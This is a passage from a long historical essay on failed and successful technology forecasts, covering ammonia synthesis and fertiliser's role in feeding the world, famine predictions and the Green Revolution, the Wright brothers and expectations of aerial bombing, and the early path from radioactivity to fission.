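3. They clean the gases, because traces of sulphur or carbon monoxide ruin the catalyst.
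4. Compressors squeeze three parts of hydrogen and one of nitrogen to some 200 times atmospheric pressure, and the mixture is heated to between 400 and 500 °C.
5. The gas flows over iron. Nitrogen molecules split on the metal's surface, and the separate atoms pick up hydrogen.
6. The plant cools the gas until the ammonia turns liquid and runs off. Only a small part of the mixture, perhaps 15 per cent, reacts on each pass, so pumps send the rest round again.

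Haber filed his patent in October 1908. In July 1909 he demonstrated the synthesis in his laboratory at Karlsruhe, where a bench-top apparatus produced about two cubic centimetres of liquid ammonia a minute. His best catalyst was osmium, a metal far too rare for industrial use. At the chemical company BASF, Alwin Mittasch and his assistants ran thousands of tests before settling on iron with small amounts of other substances mixed in.

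Carl Bosch, who led the work at BASF, had to build a reactor that would not burst. Hot hydrogen under pressure seeped into the steel walls and removed the carbon that gave them their strength. Bosch lined the reactor with soft iron, which contains little carbon, and drilled small holes through the outer steel shell so that hydrogen leaking through the lining could escape.

BASF opened the first ammonia plant at Oppau in September 1913 (Smil, 1999, *Long-Range Perspectives on Inorganic Fertilizers in Global Agriculture*). According to Slate (2013), the plant produced about 7,300 tons of nitrogen in its first year, and world production a century later was more than 120 million tons. Crookes and Haber both foresaw growth but greatly underestimated it. Crookes's 12 million tons of nitrate would have contained about 2 million tons of nitrogen, and Haber, in his Nobel lecture, expected demand to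 reach "millions of tons".

### Does it feed half the world?

Erisman et al. estimate that synthetic nitrogen fed 48 per cent of the world's population in 2008. They calculate that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. Their estimate depends on the assumption that, without synthetic fertiliser, other improvements would have raised productivity by 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000.

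The result is sensitive to that assumption. In a rough calculation, raising 1.9 by 20 per cent gives about 2.3 people per hectare, which is 53 per cent of 4.3 and leaves 47 per cent dependent on fertiliser. If better seeds, irrigation and machinery could have raised productivity by 50 per cent without extra nitrogen, the dependent share would fall to about 34 per cent.

Smil reached about 40 per cent for the 1990s by tracing nitrogen from fertiliser to food. Synthetic fertiliser supplied between 44 and 51 per cent of the nitrogen in harvested crops. Cropland supplied about 85 per cent of the nitrogen in human food protein, either directly or through animals, and pasture and fish supplied the rest. Multiplying the two shares gives 37 to 43 per cent as fertiliser's contribution to the nitrogen in food protein.

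He also approached the question using the area of farmland. In 1900 farmers fed 1.625 billion people on about 850 million hectares with almost no synthetic or mined fertiliser. The same methods on the 1.5 billion hectares farmed in the late 1990s would have fed about 2.9 billion people, or 3.2 billion with grazing and fisheries. The higher figure was 53 per cent of the population, and it assumed the poor and mostly vegetarian diet of 1900. At the average diet of the 1990s, the old methods could have fed only 40 per cent.

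These methods agree, which is reassuring, although they share some assumptions about the old way of farming. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) examines whether other sources of nitrogen could have filled the gap. In the late nineteenth century, legumes in western Europe yielded less than half as much as cereals, so farmers had little reason to plant many more. Manure mostly returns nitrogen that crops have already taken from the soil, and the supply is large today partly because synthetic fertiliser helps grow the animals' feed.

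The estimates measure how much the present population depends on synthetic fertiliser, and for that purpose "between two-fifths and a half" is well supported. They don't show that half of humanity would have starved if Haber had failed. Another chemist might have found the process a few years later, and without it many of the people who now depend on the fertiliser would never have been born.

### Explosives, pollution and dependence

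Fixed nitrogen is also the main ingredient of explosives. Crookes knew this. He lamented the nitrogen a battleship wasted in a broadside, and listed "the extinction of gunpowder" among the results of a shortage. He worried that armies would have too little nitrogen, but did not discuss what they might do with an unlimited supply.

In 1914, within a year of Oppau's opening, the Allied blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate. German chemists could react ammonia with oxygen to make nitric acid, which they used to keep the army supplied with explosives. Erisman et al. suggest that ammonia synthesis may have prevented a quick Allied victory. They also describe munitions as a central motive for developing it, although Haber spoke of food in his Nobel lecture. People close to the work therefore probably expected the military use, though it surprised some outsiders.

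Erisman et al. link synthetic nitrogen to between 100 and 150 million deaths in twentieth-century armed conflicts. The figure seems to include most of the century's war dead, even those who died of hunger or disease. Countries with access to Chilean nitrate could also have fought without Haber's process. The figure shows how widely armies used synthetic nitrogen, but it is too high as an estimate of the deaths Haber's process caused.

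The makers misjudged how dangerous the fertiliser itself was. Workers at Oppau had used small explosive charges thousands of times without an accident to loosen a mixture of ammonium sulphate and ammonium nitrate that had caked in storage. In September 1921, roughly a tenth of a store of about 4,500 tonnes exploded, killing more than 500 people and destroying much of the plant.

Pollution was much harder to foresee. Farmers used about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen in 2005, but according to Erisman et al. people ate only 17 million tonnes in crops, meat and dairy products. About 40 per cent of the fertiliser nitrogen that escapes turns back into harmless nitrogen gas. The rest moves through air, soil and water, where one molecule can do several kinds of damage. The nitrogen feeds algae in coastal waters and lets a few vigorous plants crowd out others on land. Some becomes nitrous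 oxide, a greenhouse gas. The flow of reactive nitrogen from land to coasts has doubled since pre-industrial times, and emissions of ammonia and nitric oxide to the air have risen about fivefold.

Crookes treated population growth as a fact that chemists had to respond to. Their response, synthetic fertiliser, then allowed the population to grow much further, from about 1.7 billion in 1913 to more than 8 billion now. Smil argues in *Detonator of the population explosion* that ammonia synthesis played the leading part. Medicine and sanitation also deserve much of the credit because they kept children alive, but feeding those children took the extra food that fertiliser made possible.

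Crookes wanted to end the world's dependence on one strip of Chilean desert, but synthetic fertiliser has created a new regional dependence. Factories now make hydrogen from natural gas, so a large share of the world's fertiliser trade comes from the Persian Gulf. Rahman (2026), in *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*, reports warnings of smaller harvests and higher food prices. Markets have partly adapted. In September, with the Strait of Hormuz still closed, IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping* (2026) found nitrogen prices returning to their pre-war levels, though phosphate remained scarce and expensive.

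### The famines that did not come

In 1967 the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a former diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* They argued that hunger would soon overwhelm the poorest countries and that America should give its limited food aid only to those it could save. They considered India beyond saving. A year later the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*. Its central prediction was that nothing could stop "hundreds of millions" from starving in the 1970s (*The Green Revolution is a warning, not a blueprint*, The Conversation).

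The famines of that decade killed a few million people, roughly a hundredth of what Ehrlich had predicted. India's population grew by about a quarter, from 548 million in 1971 to 683 million in 1981, but The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* notes that the country never ran out of food. The Wire gives India's wheat harvest as 16.5 million tonnes in 1968, 20 million in 1970 and 32 million in 1980, so wheat output grew faster than the population, rising by 60 per cent in the 1970s.

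Much of the increase came from new varieties that the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed in Mexico. Traditional wheat grows tall, and when farmers give it a lot of nitrogen, the heavy ears pull the stalks over and the grain rots. Borlaug crossed Mexican wheat with a short Japanese type. The new plants' stiff stems stayed upright, so they could turn far more fertiliser into grain. Breeders in the Philippines did much the same for rice. In his Nobel speech of 1970, which Smil quotes, Borlaug compared the new varieties to a catalyst and fertiliser to the fuel. People came to call this change the Green Revolution, and it was in large part a way of using the synthetic fertiliser that Haber and Bosch had made possible.

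The Conversation disputes the familiar story that these seeds saved India from famine. The timing gives some reason for caution, because the 1968 harvest, which was 45 per cent larger than that of 1967, came just after two years of severe drought. Good rain would have produced a recovery with the old seeds too. Compared with the roughly 12 million tonnes harvested in 1965, before the drought, the gain was closer to a third. Good weather cannot explain why output then kept rising for decades, so the seeds and fertiliser must have mattered a great deal in the long run, but it is much less clear whether they averted a famine in 1968.

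Ehrlich's death in March 2026, reported in Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), revived the argument about his forecast. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) rejects the suggestion that he was merely premature. It reports that large famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, and that the death rate fell by about 99 per cent. The comparison overstates farming's contribution, because most of the deaths in the 1960s came from the famine that Mao's policies caused in China. But the trend is still the opposite of what Ehrlich and the Paddocks expected.

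It is hard to argue that these warnings proved false because people acted on them. The beneficial capability already existed when both books appeared, since Borlaug had begun breeding wheat in Mexico in the 1940s and India had imported thousands of tonnes of his seed by 1966. In the terms used earlier, that capability was doubted. Ehrlich wrote that he had met nobody familiar with the situation who thought India would feed itself by 1971. Crookes had also assumed that farmers would run out of ways to grow more wheat, but he predicted catastrophe only if chemists failed, and he told them what to look for.

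Borlaug said in 1970 that the new crops had won a breathing space of perhaps three decades, and he wanted governments to use it to slow population growth. In India, fear of population growth had already shaped government policy. In 1976 the government sterilised more than 6 million people, many of them under coercion and a disproportionate number of them poor. The Breakthrough Institute reports that hundreds of men, and possibly thousands, died from botched operations and infections.

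## Aircraft and bombing

People imagined flying for centuries before anyone managed it, whereas the first farmers had no concept of cities. Experts, however, doubted that human flight was possible. In 1909 Wilbur Wright testified that people had by common consent made it "the standard of impossibility" (Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*). The FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness* quotes the Washington Post as saying on Christmas Eve 1897 that "man can't fly". Once aircraft existed, forecasters overestimated what they could do. By the late 1930s British planners expected bombers to kill hundreds of thousands of people within two months.

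### Newcomb's argument

Simon Newcomb, Clarke's example of a failure of nerve, made his case in a magazine article, *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), and again in a 1903 essay, which he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

Newcomb's main argument came from geometry. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold, because volume grows as the cube of length, but increases its wing area only fourfold. Enlarging a machine therefore leaves less wing area for each pound. He concluded that the first machine to fly would be the smallest possible one, built by a watchmaker and carrying nothing heavier than an insect.

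The law is sound, and the Wright brothers saw its effect as boys, when they built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and each flew worse than the last. But the law shows only that size is a disadvantage. Lift also grows with the square of speed, so a machine twice the size can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). If its shape is equally efficient, it then needs about 1.4 times as much power per pound. Whether a machine could carry a man therefore depended on how much power an engine could deliver for its weight, which Newcomb did not calculate.

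Engines were quickly getting lighter. In September 1901, the month Newcomb's article appeared, the engineer Octave Chanute introduced Wilbur Wright's lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901) in Chicago. Chanute recalled that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. Steam engines now weighed as little as 10 pounds per horsepower, and gas engines 12½ to 15. The aeroplane that flew in 1903 had about 12 horsepower and weighed some 750 pounds with its pilot. An engine of that power would have weighed 720 pounds at 60 pounds per horsepower, compared with 180 pounds at 15.

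Newcomb wrote in 1903 as if an inventor had to choose between steam and electricity for power. He also thought a wing needed a new metal, so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size would have come close to the weight limit, at about 1.1 tonnes, but would not have been stiff enough. Chanute had already avoided the need for such a metal by bracing two cloth-covered wings with struts and wires, like a bridge.

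He also objected that an aeroplane stays up only because it moves, so a pilot who stopped would fall as "a dead mass". Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, had already answered this by making about two thousand flights without an engine before his death in 1896.

Newcomb agreed that his law applied only to machines of the same design after Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a builder could combine many small surfaces instead of enlarging one. He also allowed that some great discovery, perhaps a way to control gravity, might make flight possible. But he concluded that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air, and he considered this as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be.

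That premise failed within months, when the Wrights flew a machine made of spruce, cotton cloth, steel wire and a petrol engine, all familiar at the time. Newcomb had reasoned from a short and partly outdated list of what was known, and treated his failure to think of a workable combination as evidence that none existed. He still doubted how useful aircraft would be, and The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) noted that he did not share the public's impression of great practical progress.

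### What the Wright brothers solved

Wilbur Wright told engineers in Chicago that builders already had adequate wings and engines, and that the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody could balance and steer one. He was right about balance but too optimistic about the wings.

Lilienthal and Chanute had kept their gliders level by shifting the pilot's body. This could not work for large machines, because a gust pushes harder on a bigger wing while the pilot weighs the same. The Wrights instead twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other, and the wind supplied the correcting force. That force increased with the size of the wing, just as the force of a gust did.

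In free flight, twisting the wings sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. The wing at the steeper angle produced more lift, but it also met more resistance and slowed down. The loss of speed could reduce lift by more than the angle had added, so the wing that should have risen dropped instead. The brothers eventually fixed this with a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting.

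Their second difficulty was lift. Their 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing, far more than anyone had thought safe, yet it lifted much less than the published tables predicted. The brothers recalled in The Century in 1908 that they had begun with complete faith in the existing data and ended by throwing it all out. In the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box about six feet long with a fan at one end, and tested small model wings in it. They tabulated results for nearly fifty shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees.

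Their measurements indicated that the wind put more pressure on a flat square at 30 degrees to it than at 45, which seemed absurd. To check, they made a weather vane from two flat plates set at 80 degrees to each other, so that each would meet the wind at 40 degrees when the vane pointed straight ahead. An ordinary vane returns to that position when disturbed. If their measurements were right, a small turn would instead put more pressure on the plate at the shallower angle and push this vane further round, until the plates stood at about 30 and 50 degrees, which is what happened.

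In the autumn of 1902 the Wright brothers made nearly a thousand glides in a glider designed from their own tables, and several covered more than 600 feet. Practice mattered as much as data. Wilbur had calculated that Lilienthal spent only about five hours in the air in five years, and he compared this to riding a bicycle through city traffic after five hours of lessons.

The Wright brothers expected to borrow the theory of propellers from shipbuilders, but found that marine engineers had only rules of thumb. They treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral and used their tables to design one. Their propeller turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had achieved. The engine produced more power than planned, which allowed them to add 150 pounds of reinforcement to the machine.

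On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four flights near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina. The first lasted 12 seconds, and the last lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet of ground against a 20-mile-an-hour wind. The flights required measurements that nobody had made properly before, but not the great discovery that Newcomb was waiting for.

### Why outsiders missed it

Five people besides the Wright brothers saw the first flights. In 1904 the brothers moved to a field near Dayton, Ohio, and invited the local newspapers. About a dozen reporters came. The wind was too light and the engine ran badly, so the machine slid off the end of its track without rising. Some of the reporters returned the next day and saw it glide 60 feet. When the reporters later heard of flights lasting several minutes, they took little interest, because airships had stayed up longer and they did not know how an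 aeroplane differed from an airship.

By October 1905 the Wright brothers could turn, circle and stay in the air for half an hour. They flew beside a road and an electric railway, in view of hundreds of people. Neither flew again until 1908, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*. They were trying to sell the machine without revealing its design. The Henry Ford's *The Wrights* says their secrecy thwarted imitators but also led people to doubt them. In the autumn of 1907 Ernest Archdeacon, a patron of French aviation, said at the Aéro-Club de France that the Wrights "may claim all they wish", as quoted in a note to *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*. Wilbur's public flights near Le Mans the following summer ended these doubts.

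For nearly five years, powered flight existed but well-informed people doubted it. Secrecy was only part of the reason. After a decade in which Lilienthal and the English glider pilot Percy Pilcher had died and expensive machines had failed, most people assumed that any report of a flying machine was unreliable.

### "Not for fifty years"

Accepting a medal from the Aéro-Club on 5 November 1908, Wilbur Wright admitted that in 1901 he had told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years (Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*). The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and later Ord in *The Precipice*, used the story to show that a technology can seem remote even to the person about to invent it.

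Michael Aird, in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, points out that the only evidence for the remark is Wilbur's own recollection seven years later. Wilbur might have invented the story to make the achievement sound more remarkable, or remembered a milder comment as stronger than it was. He might also have said it out of frustration without meaning it as an estimate. Even if he did mean it, a private remark made once in years of work is weak evidence of how far to trust forecasts that experts publish.

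One commenter replied that Aird had checked the quotation, found it accurate, and offered only speculation against the usual reading. Another argued that most expert predictions of the twentieth century have flaws like these, and that anyone who looks hard enough can find a reason to exclude a failed prediction.

*Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another version of the remark, in which Wilbur wrote that after the 1901 season he predicted men would fly some day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". He was 34 and Orville had just turned 30, so a lifetime was roughly the same as the fifty years in his other version. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. The story clearly grew in the retelling, as Aird suspected it might, but Wilbur's own two versions are similar enough that he probably did say something of the kind.

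It is harder to believe that this was his considered view. About four weeks after leaving Kitty Hawk that summer, he said in his Chicago lecture that control was the one major problem left and that the other difficulties were minor. He gave no date, but someone who thought the invention was fifty years away would not talk about it that way. His private estimate seems to have changed a lot with his mood.

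Wilbur also told the Aéro-Club that the mistake had cured him of making predictions. In January of that year, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1908), he had defended his forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Twelve days later Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit in France, though his machine was still much harder to control than the Wrights'. Wilbur still made another prediction in March 1909, declaring that no airship would ever fly from New York to Paris because no known motor could run for four days without stopping (Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future*). Flying the 3,600 miles at 40 miles an hour would take about that long. When Charles Lindbergh made the flight in 1927, his aeroplane averaged more than 100 miles an hour and his engine had to run for only 33½ hours. Like Newcomb, Wilbur had treated the performance of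 existing machines as a limit.

### A ban on bombs from balloons

The brothers also misjudged what aircraft would do to war. They expected armies to buy their machine, and in 1908 they had a contract to supply one to the American government. Orville wrote in 1917 that they had thought it would make further wars "practically impossible", since scouts in the air would spot every surprise attack. By then each side in the First World War could watch the other, and he blamed the aeroplane for the stalemate. In 1923 he added that even the most imaginative person in 1903 could not have pictured thousands of aircraft in combat within fifteen years (Today in Science History).

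Governments had discussed bombing from the air before the Wrights built their first glider. A Russian note of December 1898 proposed a ban, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, and the peace conference at The Hague adopted one the following July. The parties agreed not to launch projectiles or explosives "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature" (ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*), which covered aeroplanes even though they did not yet exist.

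The ban applied only to wars among its parties and lasted five years. The American delegate William Crozier had asked for the time limit. He argued that balloons were then too inaccurate to be useful, but that better aircraft might one day strike precisely and shorten wars. Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* lists the ban as ending on 4 September 1905 for every party, including China, which had joined less than ten months earlier.

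No conference met in time to renew it. By the time one met in 1907, several countries had steerable airships, and the larger powers had become reluctant to give them up. In the committee's vote that August, thirty powers supported renewal, though Germany would agree only if everyone else did. France, Russia and three others opposed it, and nine abstained (United Press Association's *The Peace Convention*). The new declaration was to run until the end of a third peace conference (UK Treaty Series' *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910)). Britain ratified it, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not, and the third conference never took place.

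The diplomats had foreseen the danger well enough to describe it in a treaty, but they could agree to ban bombing only until it began to look useful. In 1909 a German Zeppelin flew 850 miles without landing. Dienstbach and MacMechen (1909) noted in *The Aerial Battleship* that this distance would have taken it to London and back. Two years later an Italian pilot dropped small bombs by hand on Ottoman troops in Libya.

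### The expected knock-out blow

In H. G. Wells's 1908 novel *The War in the Air*, a fleet of German airships bombs New York. The city's leaders surrender, but the population fights on, because airships can destroy a city but cannot occupy it. The war then spreads until finance, food supplies and government collapse everywhere. Wells was right that cities would become targets and that bombing alone might not settle a war, but he greatly overestimated how easily societies would fall apart.

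The Italian general Giulio Douhet turned the idea into a military doctrine. In *The Command of the Air* (1921) he argued that no defence could stop bombers, so a country should destroy the enemy's air force on the ground and then attack its cities with explosives, fire and poison gas. He expected civilians to panic and force their government to make peace, perhaps within days. Stanley Baldwin, then second in power only to the prime minister in the British government, told the House of Commons in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through".

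Baldwin described the technology of 1932 fairly. Defenders usually learned of a raid too late to climb and meet it. In February 1935 British scientists showed that radio waves reflected from an aircraft could reveal its position, and by 1939 a chain of radar stations covered the coast that faced Germany. Most bombers still got through, especially at night, but a defence can wear down a bomber force over many raids by stopping a small share of the aircraft each time. If a force loses 5 per cent of its aircraft on each raid, only about 21 per cent of the original crews survive thirty raids (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

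The worst error was in the estimates of how many people bombs would kill or injure. In the official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), Richard Titmuss traced the British figures to a handful of raids. During the First World War, about 300 tons of bombs had killed 1,413 people in Britain and injured some 3,400, or 16 casualties a ton. London had suffered much more heavily in 1917 and 1918, and the Air Staff used those raids to derive an estimate of 50 casualties a ton, a third of them deaths.

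Planners multiplied this by the tonnage they thought an enemy could deliver. In 1924 they expected 5,000 casualties in London on the first day of a war. As their estimates of enemy bombers grew, so did the toll. By 1937 they were considering an attack of 60 days:

600 tons a day × 60 days × 50 casualties a ton = 1.8 million casualties, including 600,000 dead.

To prepare, the government issued tens of millions of gas masks, sent local authorities a million burial forms, and moved about 1.5 million people out of the cities in September 1939. A group of psychiatrists warned of three to four million cases of panic and other mental breakdown. Fear of air attack also weighed on ministers when they gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia in 1938.

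German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war, a tenth of the number forecast for two months. The closest real equivalent to the imagined attack was the bombing of London almost every night from 7 September 1940 to mid-November. Bombers dropped around 200 tons of high explosive a night and killed roughly 12,000 people, about one for each ton. The forecast was therefore about three times too high for tonnage and seventeen times too high for deaths per ton, so its death toll was about 50 times too high. The predicted gas attacks and epidemic of mental breakdown did not happen.

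The multiplier was misleading because it was based on so little bombing. On 13 June 1917 a few tons of bombs killed 162 people in London, 18 of them children at one school. Crowds had stood in the streets to watch the aircraft. A few unlucky hits like these could dominate the average, and planners had no reason to expect them to recur with every ton in a bombardment thousands of times larger. Many later bombs fell on empty ground or on buildings that earlier bombs had wrecked.

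The forecast led to the shelters and the evacuation, which certainly saved lives, but these precautions can hardly account for most of its fiftyfold error. A count of Londoners in November 1940 found that only about 40 per cent slept in any kind of shelter, and many evacuees had returned before the bombing started.

### Germany and Japan

The bombing of Germany and Japan showed that the pre-war alarm was not simply exaggeration. Allied aircraft dropped about 1.4 million tons of bombs on Germany, nearly forty times what British planners had forecast for Britain over two months. Estimates of the dead range from about 350,000 to 600,000. Deaths per ton were even lower than in London, but the tonnage was so large that the death toll came close to the British forecast.

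On some nights the bombs were far deadlier than average. In Hamburg in July 1943, thousands of small fires merged into one that drew in winds of hurricane strength and suffocated people in their shelters. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, 279 American bombers dropped 1,665 tons of bombs, nearly all incendiaries, on a crowded, mostly wooden district of Tokyo. The fire killed at least 80,000 people.

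| | Approximate deaths per ton of bombs |
|---|---|
| Britain, 1914–18 | 5 |
| British planning figure between the wars | 17 |
| London, September to November 1940 | 1 |
| Germany, whole war | 0.3 |
| Hamburg, July to August 1943 | 4 |
| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | 50 |

The planning figure was seventeen times too high for London and about three times too low for Tokyo. A planner who corrected it using the experience of 1940 would have underestimated the Tokyo raid by a factor of fifty. No single multiplier could have worked, because explosives do most of their damage where they land, while fires spread and join. When they do, weather, building materials and escape routes matter more than tonnage. Planners had a warning of this in 1923, when fires after an earthquake killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo and Yokohama.

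Douhet was wrong about panic even where the destruction matched his expectations. German arms production kept rising until the summer of 1944, and bombed civilians in Germany and Japan mostly went on working. Japan's government fought on for five months after the Tokyo raid, while bombers burned dozens of its other cities. It surrendered only after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war.

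## Nuclear weapons

On 6 August 1945 one aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima, killing roughly as many people as 279 bombers had killed in Tokyo five months earlier. The news surprised almost everyone, although novelists and physicists had been discussing atomic bombs for more than thirty years.

### Speculation before 1933

In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had studied radioactivity with Rutherford, called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that perhaps needed only a suitable detonator. The same year Rutherford suggested playfully that a wave of disintegration might turn the whole globe into helium. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces the discussion from these remarks to 1939. It notes that Soddy also saw that radioactive decay had no way to spread. In a chemical explosive, each molecule that breaks up sets off its neighbours, but the decay of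 one radioactive atom has no effect on the next.

H. G. Wells dedicated his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) to Soddy. In the novel, airmen drop "atomic bombs" by hand in a world war set in the 1950s. Korenič Tratnik's *Between science and science fiction* describes the bombs as lumps of an invented element, Carolinum, that go on exploding where they land, lose half their power every seventeen days, and leave the ground radioactive. Wells was right about the name, the targets and the contamination, but he did not foresee a single instantaneous blast, and his mechanism was only sped-up radioactive decay. Rutherford said in April 1914 that controlling the rate of decay did not look at all promising.

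By the 1920s physicists could calculate how much energy atoms contained, but they disagreed about whether anyone would ever use it. Badash and colleagues collected dozens of opinions, including these:

| Year | Scientist | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Francis Aston | The hydrogen in a pint of water could drive a liner across the Atlantic and back; releasing it may be humanity's greatest achievement |
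| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane | Possible, but only after people have travelled to the moon |
| 1933 | Ernest Lawrence | Uncertain, but "purely a matter of marksmanship" |
| 1934 | Albert Einstein | Fruitless, according to a newspaper headline |
| 1934 | Lev Landau | Possible if somebody finds a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons |
| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie | Scientists will learn to produce explosive nuclear chain reactions |
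| 1936 | Niels Bohr | The more physicists learn, the remoter the goal seems |

Usable atomic energy was therefore a doubted capability, though many eminent scientists did not doubt it. Most of these optimists had no better idea than the sceptics of how to obtain it, but Landau described the kind of reaction that eventually worked.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Rutherford told the British Association's meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. People who retell the story usually leave out the qualification. But he was not always so careful. A 1939 biography quotes him as believing that people would probably never control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

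The means available to Rutherford were particle accelerators. In 1932 two of his colleagues, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, had fired protons at lithium. A proton that hit a lithium nucleus split it into two helium nuclei and released about 17 million electronvolts (an electronvolt is a unit of energy suited to single particles). But only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the experiment used about six million times as much energy as it released. Backreaction (2011) compares this with making antimatter at a modern accelerator to fuel an engine, and calls Rutherford's remark perfectly reasonable in context.

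Rutherford may privately have suspected that nuclear energy could be put to use. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on the nucleus might some day matter to the country's defence. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* adds that he feared somebody might release the energy before people had learned to live in peace. Ord mentions a suggestion that Rutherford talked of moonshine to draw attention away from a possible weapon. This seems unlikely, because in a public lecture in January 1936 Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if somebody could find a way to produce them using little energy, and he probably would not have said so if he had been trying to hide the idea.

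### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in the London newspapers. In *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), a transcript of tapes he made around 1960, he recalls thinking of a way round the problem while crossing a street near his hotel. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them as it repels protons. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could keep a reaction going by itself.

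If each split nucleus releases two neutrons and each neutron splits another nucleus, the number of splits doubles at every step and reaches 2ⁿ after n doublings. Ten doublings give 1,024 and twenty give about a million. A kilogram of uranium 235, the form of uranium in the Hiroshima bomb, contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms. About 81 doublings would split nearly all of them, since 2⁸¹ is about 2.4 × 10²⁴. In a bomb each step takes around a hundred-millionth of a second, so the reaction lasts less than a millionth of a second and releases as much energy as roughly 20,000 tons of TNT.

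This kind of growth is easy to misjudge. In an interview on Web of Stories, a physicist to whom Szilard explained the idea in 1939 says fifty steps would split most of the nuclei. Fifty doublings would actually split less than a millionth of a gram. Almost all the energy comes in the last few steps, so a bomb has to hold together until then.

In reality some neutrons escape and others are absorbed without causing a split. The reaction grows only if each split leads, on average, to more than one other. Neutrons start throughout the lump but escape only through its surface, so a bigger lump loses a smaller share of them. The smallest lump that can sustain the reaction is the critical mass. Szilard described this concept in a 1934 patent application. He knew from Wells what a chain reaction might mean, and he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep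 it secret.

Later accounts have embellished the story. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that Szilard had the idea the next morning, and Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* has him coming straight from Rutherford's lecture, which was in another city. Badash and colleagues instead suggest that Szilard turned to neutrons only after he had taken Rutherford a scheme that used alpha particles and protons. In their account, Rutherford, who knew how rarely such particles hit anything, was so annoyed that Szilard later said he had been thrown out of the office.

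In either version, Rutherford's scepticism provoked Szilard. Aird argues in *Failures in technology forecasting?* that this makes the prediction's failure less surprising, because the prediction helped cause it. One commenter replied that Rutherford could not have expected his dismissal to prompt a discovery, so the episode shows how unpredictable technology is. Aird conceded that the connection might matter less than he had thought.

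Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction probably had very little effect on when the bomb arrived, because he had no element to make it work. He first suspected beryllium, because the published atomic masses implied that it was unstable. The physicist Hans Bethe later found that the published mass of helium was wrong and that beryllium was stable. Szilard then wanted to test all 92 elements and asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for £2,000, but Weizmann could not raise the money. After a last set of experiments on indium, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.

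### The discovery that everyone had missed

That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium splits. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting it since 1934 without realising. They had fired neutrons at uranium and produced several new radioactive substances. Every known nuclear reaction changed a nucleus only slightly, so physicists assumed the new substances were elements a little heavier than uranium. Over the next four years, laboratories in Berlin and Paris tried to identify as many as sixteen of them.

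The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but she offered no proof and had little influence. Hahn and Strassmann were not looking for this either. They thought some of the products were radium, which behaves chemically like barium. To isolate it, they used a standard method of adding barium, which carries radium out of the solution, and then separating the two. But the radioactivity stayed with the barium, so they had to conclude that these products were barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium.

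Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, worked out an explanation with her nephew Otto Frisch. A large nucleus behaves somewhat like a drop of liquid. An extra neutron can make it wobble and stretch until the electric repulsion between its two ends tears it apart. Frisch named this process fission, and the two calculated that each split releases about 200 million electronvolts, compared with a few in a chemical reaction.

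When Frisch told Bohr about fission, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Physicists had been misreading evidence of fission in their laboratories for four years. They also already had the measurements to show that splitting a heavy nucleus in two would release energy, but Badash and colleagues found no sign that anyone had speculated about it.

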